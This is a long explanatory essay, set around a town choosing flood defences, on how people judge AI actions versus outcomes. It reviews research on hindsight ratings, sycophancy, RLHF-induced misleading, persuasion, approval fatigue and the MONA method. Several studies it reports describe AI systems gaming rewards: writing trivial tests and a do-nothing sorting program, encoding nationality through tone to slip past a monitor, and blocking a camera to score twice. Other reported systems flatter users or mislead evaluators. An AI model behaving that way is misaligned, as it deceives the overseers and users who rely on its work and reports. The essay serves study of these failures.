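Hindsight introduces outcome bias, so a resident who sees one simulated flood may condemn a sensible levee. Rating many simulated runs would reduce the effect of luck. In the earlier example, the levee had an 80% chance of holding and was worth 80 points if it held and −100 if it didn't. If residents gave those ratings to 100 runs, 20 of which ended in a flood, the average would be 44, which is the proposal's expected value.

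### If the simulation is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that hindsight ratings can help even when the simulation contains mistakes, because the mistakes don't depend on what the chatbot said. The chatbot gains nothing by convincing a customer that a television is 8K if the simulator isn't given that claim. To test this, they replaced the large model that simulated the outcomes with the much smaller model behind the chatbot. The true score fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the −0.71 with immediate ratings.

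This is reassuring about flattery but less so about bad plans, because a simulator's mistake can favour one action even if nobody influenced the simulator. If a simulator put the chance of a flood at 5% instead of 20%, the levee would seem worth 0.95 × 80 − 0.05 × 100 = 71 points instead of 44. It would then beat a buyout worth 60, and the town would choose the wrong project even if residents rated every simulated outcome perfectly.

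The shop is also unusually easy to simulate, because the outcome depends mainly on a list of product features. A model simulating the town would have to predict where people will build over several decades. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query may not capture processes with many stages, and suggest simulations that adapt to the situation.

A simulation also has to stop somewhere. The researchers prove that if it covers N steps into the future, leaving out the rest can change the comparison between two options by at most

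γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

Here r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in a single step, and γ is how much each step counts compared with the one before. Suppose each step is a year worth between 0 and 1 point. If γ is 0.9, the whole future is worth at most 10 points, and a 30-year simulation leaves out at most about 0.4 of them. If γ is 0.99, those limits rise to 100 and about 74. The proof therefore guarantees little for a town that cares about later generations almost as much as its own, and it doesn't cover mistakes within the simulated years.

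### Asking whether each step helped

Evaluators may also need to be asked the right question to make good use of hindsight. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this using AI "decision models" as the judges. These models choose between options or give a score instead of writing text. Most of the tests took place in ALFWorld, a text game in which an AI agent does household chores.

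A decision model called JEV completed only 43% of the chores itself. It completed 71% of tasks with two parts that could be done in either order, such as putting two pencils in a drawer, but only 15% of tasks in which one part had to come first. For example, when told to put a heated mug on a table, it would often put the mug there without heating it first.

The researchers then had JEV score single actions from recorded episodes. They gave it either the steps up to and including the action or the whole episode with no label showing whether the task had succeeded. They also varied the question, asking either how likely the task was to succeed after the action or whether the action had made "a useful contribution toward completing the goal".

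In one episode, an agent put a cold mug in a cabinet, took it out again, heated it in the microwave and put it back. JEV's score for opening the microwave rose from 0.20 out of 1, based only on the steps so far, to 0.76, based on the whole episode, because the later steps showed what the microwave was for. Its score for putting the cold mug away fell from 0.79 to 0.60.

Once the whole episode is visible, however, the question about success has the same answer for every action in it. JEV gave an average of 0.63 to actions that achieved part of the goal and 0.58 to actions that changed nothing. When asked whether the action had helped, it gave averages of 0.66 and 0.30. This version also included a direct warning against outcome bias, which said that later failure doesn't erase useful progress and that later success doesn't make a pointless detour useful.

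Liu and colleagues next used the scores to train a small language model to do the chores. The usual outcome-based method gives every action in an episode the same credit, according to how the episode ended. They added half the difference between an action's score and the average score for attempts at the same task:

credit for the action = credit for the outcome + 0.5 × (score − average score)

If the average were 0.50, opening the microwave would earn an extra 0.13. The table shows how many tasks the small model completed after each kind of training, including training in a simulated online shop.

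| What JEV saw and what it answered | Chores | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No scores from JEV, outcome rewards only | 72.8% | 56.8% |
| Steps so far: will the task succeed? | 79.0% | 67.7% |
| Steps so far: did the action help? | 78.3% | 66.6% |
| Whole episode: will the task succeed? | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| Whole episode: did the action help? | 82.9% | 71.4% |

JEV's scores gave the best results when it saw the whole episode and judged whether each action had helped. Showing it the whole episode but asking about success instead produced a worse household agent than outcome rewards alone. Hindsight helped most on chores where the order of steps mattered. On those chores, the best combination completed 86.8% of tasks, at least 6.9 percentage points more than any other use of JEV's scores.

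But scores based only on the steps so far also helped considerably, which is encouraging for methods such as MONA, in which an evaluator approves each step before its consequences appear. When JEV saw only the steps so far, asking it to judge the action worked about as well as asking it to predict the outcome. Few studies compare these two kinds of question using the same judge and the same tasks.

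Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The researchers tested each trained model three times but appear to have trained it only once in each setting, and they took the figures for outcome rewards alone from another paper. The best combination beat the next best by about four points for chores and three for shopping.

The judges were also models, working on tasks with clear goals and no more than 30 actions, and the hindsight they received was a record of what had really happened. People judging a levee would have to wait decades for such a record or use a simulation instead. With a simulation, their judgment of whether the levee had helped would depend on how realistic the simulated floods were.

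## What happens to ratings when a system is trained to win them

Suppose a resident judges 99 of every 100 flood proposals correctly and badly overrates the other. She would do well on most tests of stability or validity. But if the planner drafts a thousand proposals and the town builds the one she rates highest, it will almost certainly build one of her mistakes. The chance that a batch of n proposals contains at least one that she overrates is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or 10% for ten proposals, 63% for a hundred and more than 99.99% for a thousand. Her judgment hasn't become worse, but the town now relies on her rating of the top-scoring proposal rather than of an ordinary one.

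### Why the top rating is usually too high

Raters tend to overrate the winning proposal even when they have no particular blind spot. Suppose the planner drafts several equally good proposals, and each rating misses the true value by a random amount that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The top-rated proposal is then the one whose error is most in its favor. On average, raters overrate it by about 1.5σ if there are ten proposals, 2.5σ if there are 100 and 3.2σ if there are 1,000.

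Real proposals differ in quality, so choosing the top one also tends to find a better one. If the true values follow a bell curve with spread τ, the share of the winner's lead over the average proposal that reflects real quality is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The table assumes an error spread of 10 points. In the last two columns, the true values also have a spread of 10.

| Proposals rated | Overrating if all are equally good | Real lead if they differ | Overrating if they differ |
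|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
| 100 | 25 | 18 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 23 | 23 |

A town that rates 1,000 proposals gets a better plan than a town that rates ten, but its plan also falls further short of its rating. The top-rated plan of the 1,000 is rated 46 points above average but is actually only 23 points better. If the errors were spread twice as widely as the real differences between plans, only a fifth of the lead would be real.

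This arithmetic favours whichever kind of rating has smaller errors. If the errors have a spread of 6 points for ratings of described futures and 10 points for ratings of actions, the top-rated of 100 equally good options is rated 15 points too high when people rate futures and 25 points too high when they rate actions. This assumes that the planner describes every future accurately, which is doubtful if it gains from high ratings.

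Averaging many residents' ratings would reduce random errors but not the mistakes that residents share. The proposals at the top of a long list would then tend to be the ones that benefit most from those mistakes.

### When the system learns from the ratings

Each round of training on ratings makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, whereas picking the highest-rated draft only selects among answers the system already produces. An error that raters rarely catch might appear in one answer in a hundred at first and in half of them later. A developer's measurement of the raters' accuracy from before training would then no longer apply.

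Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured this with human evaluators. They trained small language models on two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. They based the training reward on an imitation of human judgment, not on whether the output was right.

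People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. For the questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments. The table has two entries for question answering because Wen and colleagues tried two rewards, one based on judgments of this task and one on general preferences between chatbots.

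| Task | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs that evaluators approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training than before. With the task-specific reward, evaluators were wrong more often than chance. They were still making an effort, since they spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540). The error rate rose for at least 71% of evaluators in every setting. When Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness instead, the answers improved and the remaining wrong ones misled people far less often. That comparison is the best evidence that the reward caused the problem, rather than training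 itself.

The models were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time might have done better. The programming reward was based on whether a program passed two simple tests, not on human ratings. The test results matched the students' verdicts about as well as those verdicts matched one another. But these evaluators could inspect finished work, while someone rating a proposed levee or an account of 2060 has much less evidence to judge from.

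Later work supports this. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that training on feedback raised the share of answers with a top rating by 48%, to more than 80%, while misleading language also became more common. On political questions, such language increased modestly, by between about 4% and 10%. In the simulated shop of Liang and colleagues, training on immediate ratings also left customers satisfied but badly served.

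### Flattering advice

Before OpenAI launched the over-agreeable GPT-4o update, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. None of them named flattery as the problem, and the checks that decided a launch did not include a test for it. The standard evaluations and the trial users' ratings were good, so OpenAI went ahead. It has since committed to blocking launches on qualitative evidence even when user ratings are good, and in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* it promised to weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. This is one company's account of one mistake, but here a few people who examined the model at length noticed something that a much larger number of quick ratings did not reveal.

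Controlled experiments have since tested whether people rate flattery more highly. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 1,605 Americans read about a personal conflict and imagine being the person an online community had judged to be in the wrong. Each then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the community. Another 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed or criticised what they had done.

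People rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to go back to the same adviser. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 10% in the live conversations and by 21% and 28% in the imagined ones. Telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its effect on them. Participants often described the affirming chatbot as "objective" or "fair".

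In the imagined conflicts, people gave higher ratings to the advice that was worse by the community's verdict. Nobody knows who was right in the real conflicts, so some of the affirming advice there may have been sound. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so part of the gap in ratings could reflect a dislike of criticism rather than a taste for praise.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly with three unlabelled chatbots, one flattering, one neutral and one challenging, and then pick one to continue with. The flattering one was chosen by 54.6% of them. People who picked it were more likely to say it understood them best, while those who picked the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. In a separate group of 391 people,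 those who used the flattering chatbot rated it no higher for practical advice and new perspectives than others rated the neutral one.

A thumbs-up may be quite a valid measure of whether someone felt understood, but it becomes misleading when a developer treats it as a measure of whether the advice was good. Continued use doesn't seem to correct the ratings. In a three-week study of 1,364 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of a flattering chatbot kept rating their conversations as more helpful than other users did. They also reported slightly less satisfaction with their interactions with real people, at 5.51 on a seven-point scale against 5.70 for users of a neutral chatbot. Nobody independently assessed the advice, so the study can't show whether the flattering chatbot's advice was worse, or by how much.

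### Ratings before and after regret

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related problem in 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used an AI model to flag exchanges that could leave a user with false beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in about one conversation in 1,300, according to Anthropic's summary of the research.

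The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a larger share of thumbs-ups than average. Ratings were below average when there were signs that the user's values or actions had actually been distorted. For example, some people sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. But people who had adopted false beliefs, and seemed to have acted on them, still gave high ratings.

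A hindsight rating can only reflect what the rater has found out. She soon learns that a message was a mistake if it starts a quarrel with her sister, but she may never learn that a conspiracy theory she has come to believe is false.

The drop in ratings is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the signs Sharma and colleagues searched for often included expressions of regret, and people who regret something are unlikely to praise it. Users also choose which conversations to rate, and each rating covers a whole conversation. The researchers could not know how the same person would have rated a more careful reply.

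In their last experiment, they wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to get a model to take over a user's judgment, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model to pick the best. This reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, rather than just those that got a thumbs-up. Choosing the highest-scoring reply neither substantially increased this behaviour nor reduced it. A reward based on broader criteria evidently needn't amplify what users like in the moment, though this one didn't screen it out either. The model that graded the replies was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect, and picking the best of 32 replies applies much less pressure than full training.

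### Approving an agent's next command

In the flattery studies, people rated advice or conversations. Coding agents are closer to the levee proposal because many of them ask for permission before they run a command, and each request is a proposed action in the strict sense. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who get many such requests stop paying attention to them.

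Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are harmless, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them. To find out how many dangerous commands people would catch, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

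Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands, and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on.

The testers were not risking their own code, and people guarding their own files may be more careful. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing permission requests with the checker. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is wide, and the decline over a session is consistent with fatigue. If a developer trained an agent on approvals like these, the agent would be rewarded for about 86% of its dangerous commands, so the training would do little to discourage them.

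People are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those the agent presents. Perhaps this is because a plan comes up once and determines hours of work, but plans may also be wrong more often than single commands. Either way, a developer can learn more from the answers. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, the amount in a fair coin toss. That maximum drops to about 0.19 bits when people say yes 97% of the time, but only to about 0.96 bits when they say yes 61% of the time.

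So the size of the action matters. A resident who had to approve every lorryload of clay for the levee would soon do so without much thought, although she might object strongly to the project as a whole. This weakness comes from approving small steps frequently, and it doesn't affect every judgment of an action.

### How far AI can move opinions about policy

Most experiments on AI persuasion measure agreement with political positions, many of which amount to judgments of proposed actions. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models. The model argued for a set position on one of 707 issues, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

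Instructions to provide facts and evidence made the models most persuasive, and conversations under those instructions moved opinions by an average of 10.6 points relative to a control group. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.9 points, or 41%, more than a 200-word message written by the same model, so the message alone moved them by about 7 points. Residents would read an account of 2060 in roughly the same form as that message. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the conversations remained.

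Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a reward model to predict how far each reply would change a person's mind, then had the language model send the highest-scoring of at least 12 candidates. This increased persuasion by 2.3 points for openly available models with only basic conversational training, but by about 0.6 for models that companies had already trained extensively. Across the experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

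People had little chance to check those claims. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and one version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to provide information. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) likewise links AI's advantage over skilled human persuaders to the number of checkable claims.

These experiments paid people to hear an argument, so the effects they found may be larger than those in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot to use for several months. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever it came up naturally. Another group used an ordinary chatbot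 for the same eight weeks, then had one conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of occasional arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month, in percentage points | 1 (no clear difference from zero) | 21 |

The main obstacle was getting the subject to come up. Even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy, 40% of the first group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. But lack of exposure can't explain the whole gap. Even if the entire effect came from the other 60%, it would be only about 0.06 standard deviations among them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark evidently has much less effect than a sustained argument. Timing may matter too, because the researchers measured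 the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended.

This is reassuring about everyday use of chatbots, but less so about ratings. When the town asks a resident to rate a proposal, she has the planner's case in front of her and has agreed to think about it, so she is in much the same position as the people whose support shifted by 21 points. She would be better protected if she also heard from an opponent of the levee. The participants in the open conversation did not hear from an opponent.

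### What a rater can check

None of these experiments had people rate a described future, so they don't show whether judgments of actions or of futures are easier to manipulate. The best available guide is what a rater can check about each.

A resident who reads a proposal to "raise the levee by a metre" can ask what the work would cost and find out how other towns fared after doing the same. Within a year or two she can see whether the builders did what they promised, but she can't check where the project will lead. If she reads a description of the town in 2060 instead, she can check that it is consistent and that its starting figures match today's town. She would have to wait decades to check the rest.

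A description of a future also gives its writer more ways to raise the rating than a one-line proposal does. Suppose the planner writes 100 accounts of the same future town, and differences in wording shift the ratings with a standard deviation of 4 points. The top-rated account will then score about 10 points more than the typical one, though the town is the same in both. A page about 2060 also has space for details that make it more believable but less likely to come true. And a planner may be able to get a high rating for a future town that it has no means of bringing about, whereas any step it proposes has to be one the town can then carry out.

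These are good reasons to expect descriptions written by the system under evaluation to be easier to manipulate than plain proposals, but few proposals are plain. Once the planner adds a paragraph about what the higher levee will do for the town, the resident is reading a short description of the future along with the proposed action, and the support for basic income shows how far an advocate can shift a judgment of a policy. If the town removes the paragraph, she has to rely on her own forecast.

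The town could instead have someone else write the accounts, such as a forecaster who gains nothing from a high rating and never sees the planner's arguments. Hindsight simulation relies on the same separation. Separating the roles would remove the planner's reason to polish the prose, but the residents still couldn't check whether the forecaster was right.

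## Training AI systems on approval of their next action

If a planner will exploit the residents' mistakes, the town can at least try to stop it from planning several moves ahead to do so. Christiano suggested a planner that always takes the next step people would most approve of, rather than aiming at a particular future. Researchers at Google DeepMind turned a version of this idea into a training method in 2025. Their experiments show how the method changes an AI system's incentives, but they don't measure how good people's approval would be, because no human rated anything in them.

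### The step an overseer would rate highest

In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, Christiano imagines an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate every available option, from 0 to 1, if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur usually can't be certain of the rating, so it averages the ratings Hugh might give, weighted by how likely each one is. It takes the action with the highest average, then repeats the process.

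Suppose the town's planner estimates a 70% chance that a resident who spent an afternoon on the levee proposal would rate it 0.9, and a 30% chance that she would notice a drainage problem and rate it 0.2. The expected rating is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the planner predicts with certainty that she would rate a pumping station 0.75, it proposes the pumping station instead.

The planner predicts what the resident would say if she spent an afternoon considering a proposed action, so she doesn't have to spend it. One person can then oversee far more decisions than she could read about, with each judged as if she had thought about it for longer than would be worth her time. If the predictions are right, this is a much better standard than a thumbs-up clicked after ten seconds. To learn to make them, the planner would probably need many real ratings from people who had spent hours on their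 judgments.

Christiano gave several reasons to train agents on approval of their next action rather than have them pursue an outcome. An overseer who judged outcomes would need to be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the whole future of the universe, whereas one who judges individual actions can start small. As agents improve, they can help people oversee the next ones better. This approach also allows correction, because the agent will change its own design, or even its overseer, if the overseer approves.

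He also expected milder failures. If Hugh were apathetic and rated everything superficially, Arthur would do a half-hearted job and somebody would soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the mistake, because anyone who discovered it would stop the agent from reaching that goal.

This last argument works better for careless ratings than for ratings with a consistent blind spot. A planner that searches a thousand proposals for the highest rating will tend to find one that the residents overrate, as the last section showed. Christiano recognised that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and that an agent that maximised his approval might find those actions and take them. Christiano proposed making Arthur's internal decisions depend on approval too. Arthur then wouldn't look for flaws in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh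 wouldn't approve of looking. Christiano thought the most important open question was probably whether anyone could build a capable agent this way.

The other limit is competence. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so the weaker judge limits the quality of its decisions. In chess, Arthur would play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when better ones exist. Christiano hoped to get around this by having Hugh rate smaller choices, such as which lines of play Arthur should explore next. Billions of sensible small choices might make Arthur a much better player than Hugh.

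The overseer, Hugh, still has to forecast. Christiano says Hugh should rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences. The inheritance argument therefore applies to Hugh as much as to any resident, though he has a few hours to make the forecast and needs to get it right for only one step at a time.

### How to rate a risky bridge

The essay on Arbital includes an example of how ratings can go wrong even when the overseer knows everything. Arthur, an AI, is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. It assigns a 1% chance to the bridge collapsing and believes that Hugh, the overseer, knows for certain whether it will. Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0.

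Crossing is best if the bridge is sound, so its expected rating is 0.99. Waiting is best only if the bridge is about to fall, so its expected rating is 0.01. Arthur drives across because the rule favors the action most likely to be best, regardless of how bad crossing would be if the bridge fell.

Christiano offers two fixes and suggests using both. Hugh could rate each action by what Arthur knew at the time, and give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knew the bridge was safe. He could also scale the ratings to the stakes, with a terrible rating for driving into the river and a tiny penalty for needless caution. If waiting scores 0.995 when the bridge is sound and 1 when it isn't, its expected rating is about 0.995, which is higher than the 0.99 for crossing.

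The second fix only works if Hugh's ratings are very precise. If he gave needless caution a 0.9, which sounds lenient, waiting would average 0.901 and Arthur would cross. With these odds, the rating has to be above about 0.99 to keep Arthur off the bridge. People may not make distinctions that fine, given that they would pay barely more to save 200,000 birds than 2,000. The first fix is also difficult, because Hugh has to ignore what he knows about the bridge, and people find it hard to ignore how a decision turned out once they know.

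### Giving each step its own reward

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduces Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, a Google DeepMind method designed to prevent reward hacking in which an agent uses one step to set up a high score at a later one.

Suppose the planner takes ten steps and residents rate each from 1 to 10. Useful public works score 6. A free river cruise for everyone would score only 3 as a use of the town's money, but it would put people in such a good mood that they rated every later step 8. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total:

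ten useful steps: 10 × 6 = 60

one cruise, then nine useful steps: 3 + 9 × 8 = 75

So an agent trained in the ordinary way would learn to start with the cruise, because training gives the cruise credit for the ratings that follow it. This can happen even if every rating is honest.

MONA cuts that link. The agent learns to maximise, for each step separately,

reward = immediate result + approval

where approval is the evaluator's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. Later rewards don't flow back, so the planner compares 6 with 3 and skips the cruise. It can still learn to do things that pay off years later, such as ordering a geological survey, as long as the evaluator can see why they would. All its foresight has to come through her.

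Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later situations or later rewards, but it does have an incentive to influence the approval it gets now. MONA does nothing to discourage the agent from writing a misleading paragraph about the levee if that would raise today's rating. The same is true of flattery, because one reply is enough to flatter someone.

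Ordinary training from human feedback already works much like this when people rate one chatbot reply at a time, as the researchers acknowledge in an April 2025 follow-up post on *MONA*. The two approaches can differ for agents that act over many steps, where developers can reward the whole sequence.

### Three tests

In the first test, a small Google language model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another model scored the test cases for being valid and correct but didn't check whether they covered the problem. The program's score was mainly the share of test cases it passed. (The model already programmed well, so the researchers told it to act like a "bad programmer" to leave it something to learn.)

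With ordinary training, the model learned to write easy tests. Asked for a program to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program returned its input unchanged, so it passed all ten tests but would have failed on almost any other list. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten training runs of each kind, models trained with MONA scored lower on their own tests and higher on a separate set of good tests.

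In the second test, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

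The MONA model got roughly the highest score that should have been possible without using nationality, while the ordinarily trained model scored higher. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality hardly ever found one, because the ordinarily trained model had learned to convey it through tone. It described an English applicant's finances more gloomily than a Welsh applicant's identical finances, and the English applicant was the one to reject according to the data. Swapping only the nationalities sharply lowered this model's score but didn't change the MONA model's.

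The researchers suspect that earlier safety training, rather than the monitor, made the model reluctant to discuss nationality openly. In one run they accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty, so that the model gained points for mentioning nationality, and the model still conveyed it through tone.

The third test was a game on a four-by-four grid. An agent earns a point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole, and the game ends once it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. If the honest route takes 5 moves, it scores 0.95; if blocking the camera takes 15, it scores 1.85. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, while one trained with MONA pushed in a single box. An agent that always blocked the camera at first also stopped doing so when trained with MONA,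 which suggests that MONA changes what training rewards and doesn't only keep the agent from discovering the trick.

In the two language-model tests, the researchers gave both methods the same feedback and varied only whether later rewards counted towards earlier steps. This is strong evidence that not counting them that way prevented the cheating. But each task had two steps, and the researchers chose the tasks because cheating would be easy to see. The approval came from language models or from a formula.

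### Noisy approval and approval based on results

Farquhar and colleagues tested how accurate the approval has to be by adding random errors to it. In the camera game, they could calculate exactly how promising each position was for an agent that plays as intended, and they used that figure as perfect approval. In some versions, the errors they added had a standard deviation of 0.9, almost as large as the reward for a box.

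Bigger errors in the approval made the agent more likely to fail at the task. Letting it also count a few later rewards helped it recover, but when it counted too many, it began to cheat by blocking the camera. Even with large errors, the researchers found a planning distance at which the agent did well without cheating. An agent that received no approval and looked only one step ahead did poorly at the task but cheated less than one with very noisy approval.

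The researchers added random noise but didn't try errors that consistently favour one kind of step. Their result is therefore encouraging for a town with erratic raters, but less so for one whose residents all think a levee removes the danger.

In the loan task, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model read each summary and make the decision, then used the result as the approval for the summary instead of asking a model to rate it. The agent learned to write summaries whose tone nudged the copy towards the decision that matched the applicant's nationality. The return of cheating was more surprising because training still covered only one step at a time, and the result of a decision looks like better information than an opinion.

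Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the evaluator, without reference to what happens after the agent takes it. They describe a range of options, from safer to riskier:

| Where the approval comes from | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The evaluator predicts how she would finish the job herself | Rules out anything she couldn't carry out |
| She predicts how useful the step is, given that the agent will continue | Rules out steps whose value she can't see |
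| She asks a prediction market or a research team | They may foresee a high score and not mention that the agent will get it by cheating |
| She finishes the job herself in a simulation | The agent can nudge her into completing its trick |
| The agent finishes the job in a simulation | Brings back most of the incentives of ordinary training |
| The agent finishes the job in reality | The same as ordinary training |

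They expect the second option to be the right one in many cases. Their advice conflicts with hindsight simulation, in which evaluators see simulated results before giving ratings. The two methods address different failures. A simulated purchase exposes a lie about a television that MONA would miss, but an agent that learns from simulated results over many steps can learn to set up results that look good. A town worried about both failures would have to decide which one its planner was more likely to commit.

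### What it costs, and who has repeated it

An agent trained with MONA will almost by definition score lower on the measured reward than one trained to maximise it. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert observers first thought it was a blunder and later called it brilliant. An overseer who approved moves based on how good they seemed would probably have trained the program not to play it.

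An agent trained this way can still do better than its overseer. Suppose an engineer would normally begin by dredging and end up with a flood plan worth 60 points. If she can tell that starting with a pumping station and then carrying on as usual would be worth 70, the agent learns to start with the pumping station. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent does at least as well as the expert when approval reflects the true value of taking an action and then continuing as the expert would. It is uncertain whether an engineer can estimate that value correctly for a levee.

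In 2025, MONA's creators advised developers not to use it on the systems of the time, because monitoring could still catch most cheating and the stakes were limited. They intended MONA for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow.

There has been little independent replication. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, repackaged the code for the camera game and confirmed the main contrast using the original team's released data, without fully retraining the agents. He then replaced the perfect approval with approval learned from examples. Two simple models estimated how likely a move was to belong to intended play and to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates.

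| | Ordinary training | MONA, perfect approval | MONA, best run with learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Did the task as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |

As Heath acknowledges, the last column isn't much of a success for safety, because an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole isn't capable enough to cheat. He trained these agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and mostly ran each version once. More training might have produced a competent agent or a cheating one. The experiment does show that the original results relied on better approval than anyone would have in practice.

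### How big a step should be

MONA's benefits depend on what counts as one step, since an agent can still cheat within a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making steps as large as the evaluator can assess accurately, but small enough, with a margin of safety, that no single step could do unacceptable harm. In a January 2025 post about the work, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single actions are easier to evaluate because they give an agent fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation and are less likely to lead to situations no human has encountered.

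This argument leaves out that very small steps require people to review many more requests. The testers who approved dangerous commands from a coding agent were judging about the smallest steps possible, and they got worse as the number of requests increased. In a discussion below the post, one of the researchers advised against asking for approval of every click and suggested steps of perhaps 100 clicks.

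Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, offer a simple model of the opposite problem, proposals too large to assess. A user accepts a change if the improvement seems to outweigh the effort of checking it, and the effort grows with the distance *d* between the proposal and the present state:

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^−κ(gain − ρ × g(d)))

Here κ is how decisively the user responds, ρ is how much distance puts her off, and g sets how quickly the effort grows. In one of their illustrations, κ is 1, the gain equals the distance, and the effort is half the distance squared:

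| Distance | Gain | Effort | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 18% |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2% |

The largest change is the most valuable but almost certain to fail. If the planner split it into four steps of distance 1, it would have about a 15% chance (0.62⁴) of getting all four accepted at the first attempt.

Zhu and colleagues also show that a planner learns most about ρ from proposals that the user will probably reject, which in this example are at a distance of about 3. The planner learns little from a proposal close to the present state, because almost anyone would find it easy to check, or from the refusal of a very distant one, because that refusal is expected.

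They tested a planner that takes all this into account on simulated users. Each user had a hidden goal, and the planner had five proposals to reach it. When checking was hard, the planner succeeded in 51.5% of 200 runs. Planners that considered only the next response succeeded in 21.5% if they learned about the individual user and 20% if they relied on averages. When checking was easy, looking further ahead brought no benefit.

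The model assumes that distance makes people less willing to accept a proposal, and it was not tested on real people. It also covers whether people accept a proposal, not how accurately they judge it. In the model, people reject proposals that are hard to check, whereas the testers with the coding agent approved them. For a town, refusing a good plan because it is too big to understand may do less harm than approving a bad one.

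Splitting a plan into steps can also be a form of manipulation. Residents who would reject raising a levee by four metres might approve raising it by one metre on four separate occasions, with new streets built behind it each time. Each approval could be honest, and no step would need an earlier one to set it up. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah accept that people may think each step towards a bad result is the best one available. An evaluator can guard against this only by asking where the steps lead, which again requires her to judge a future.

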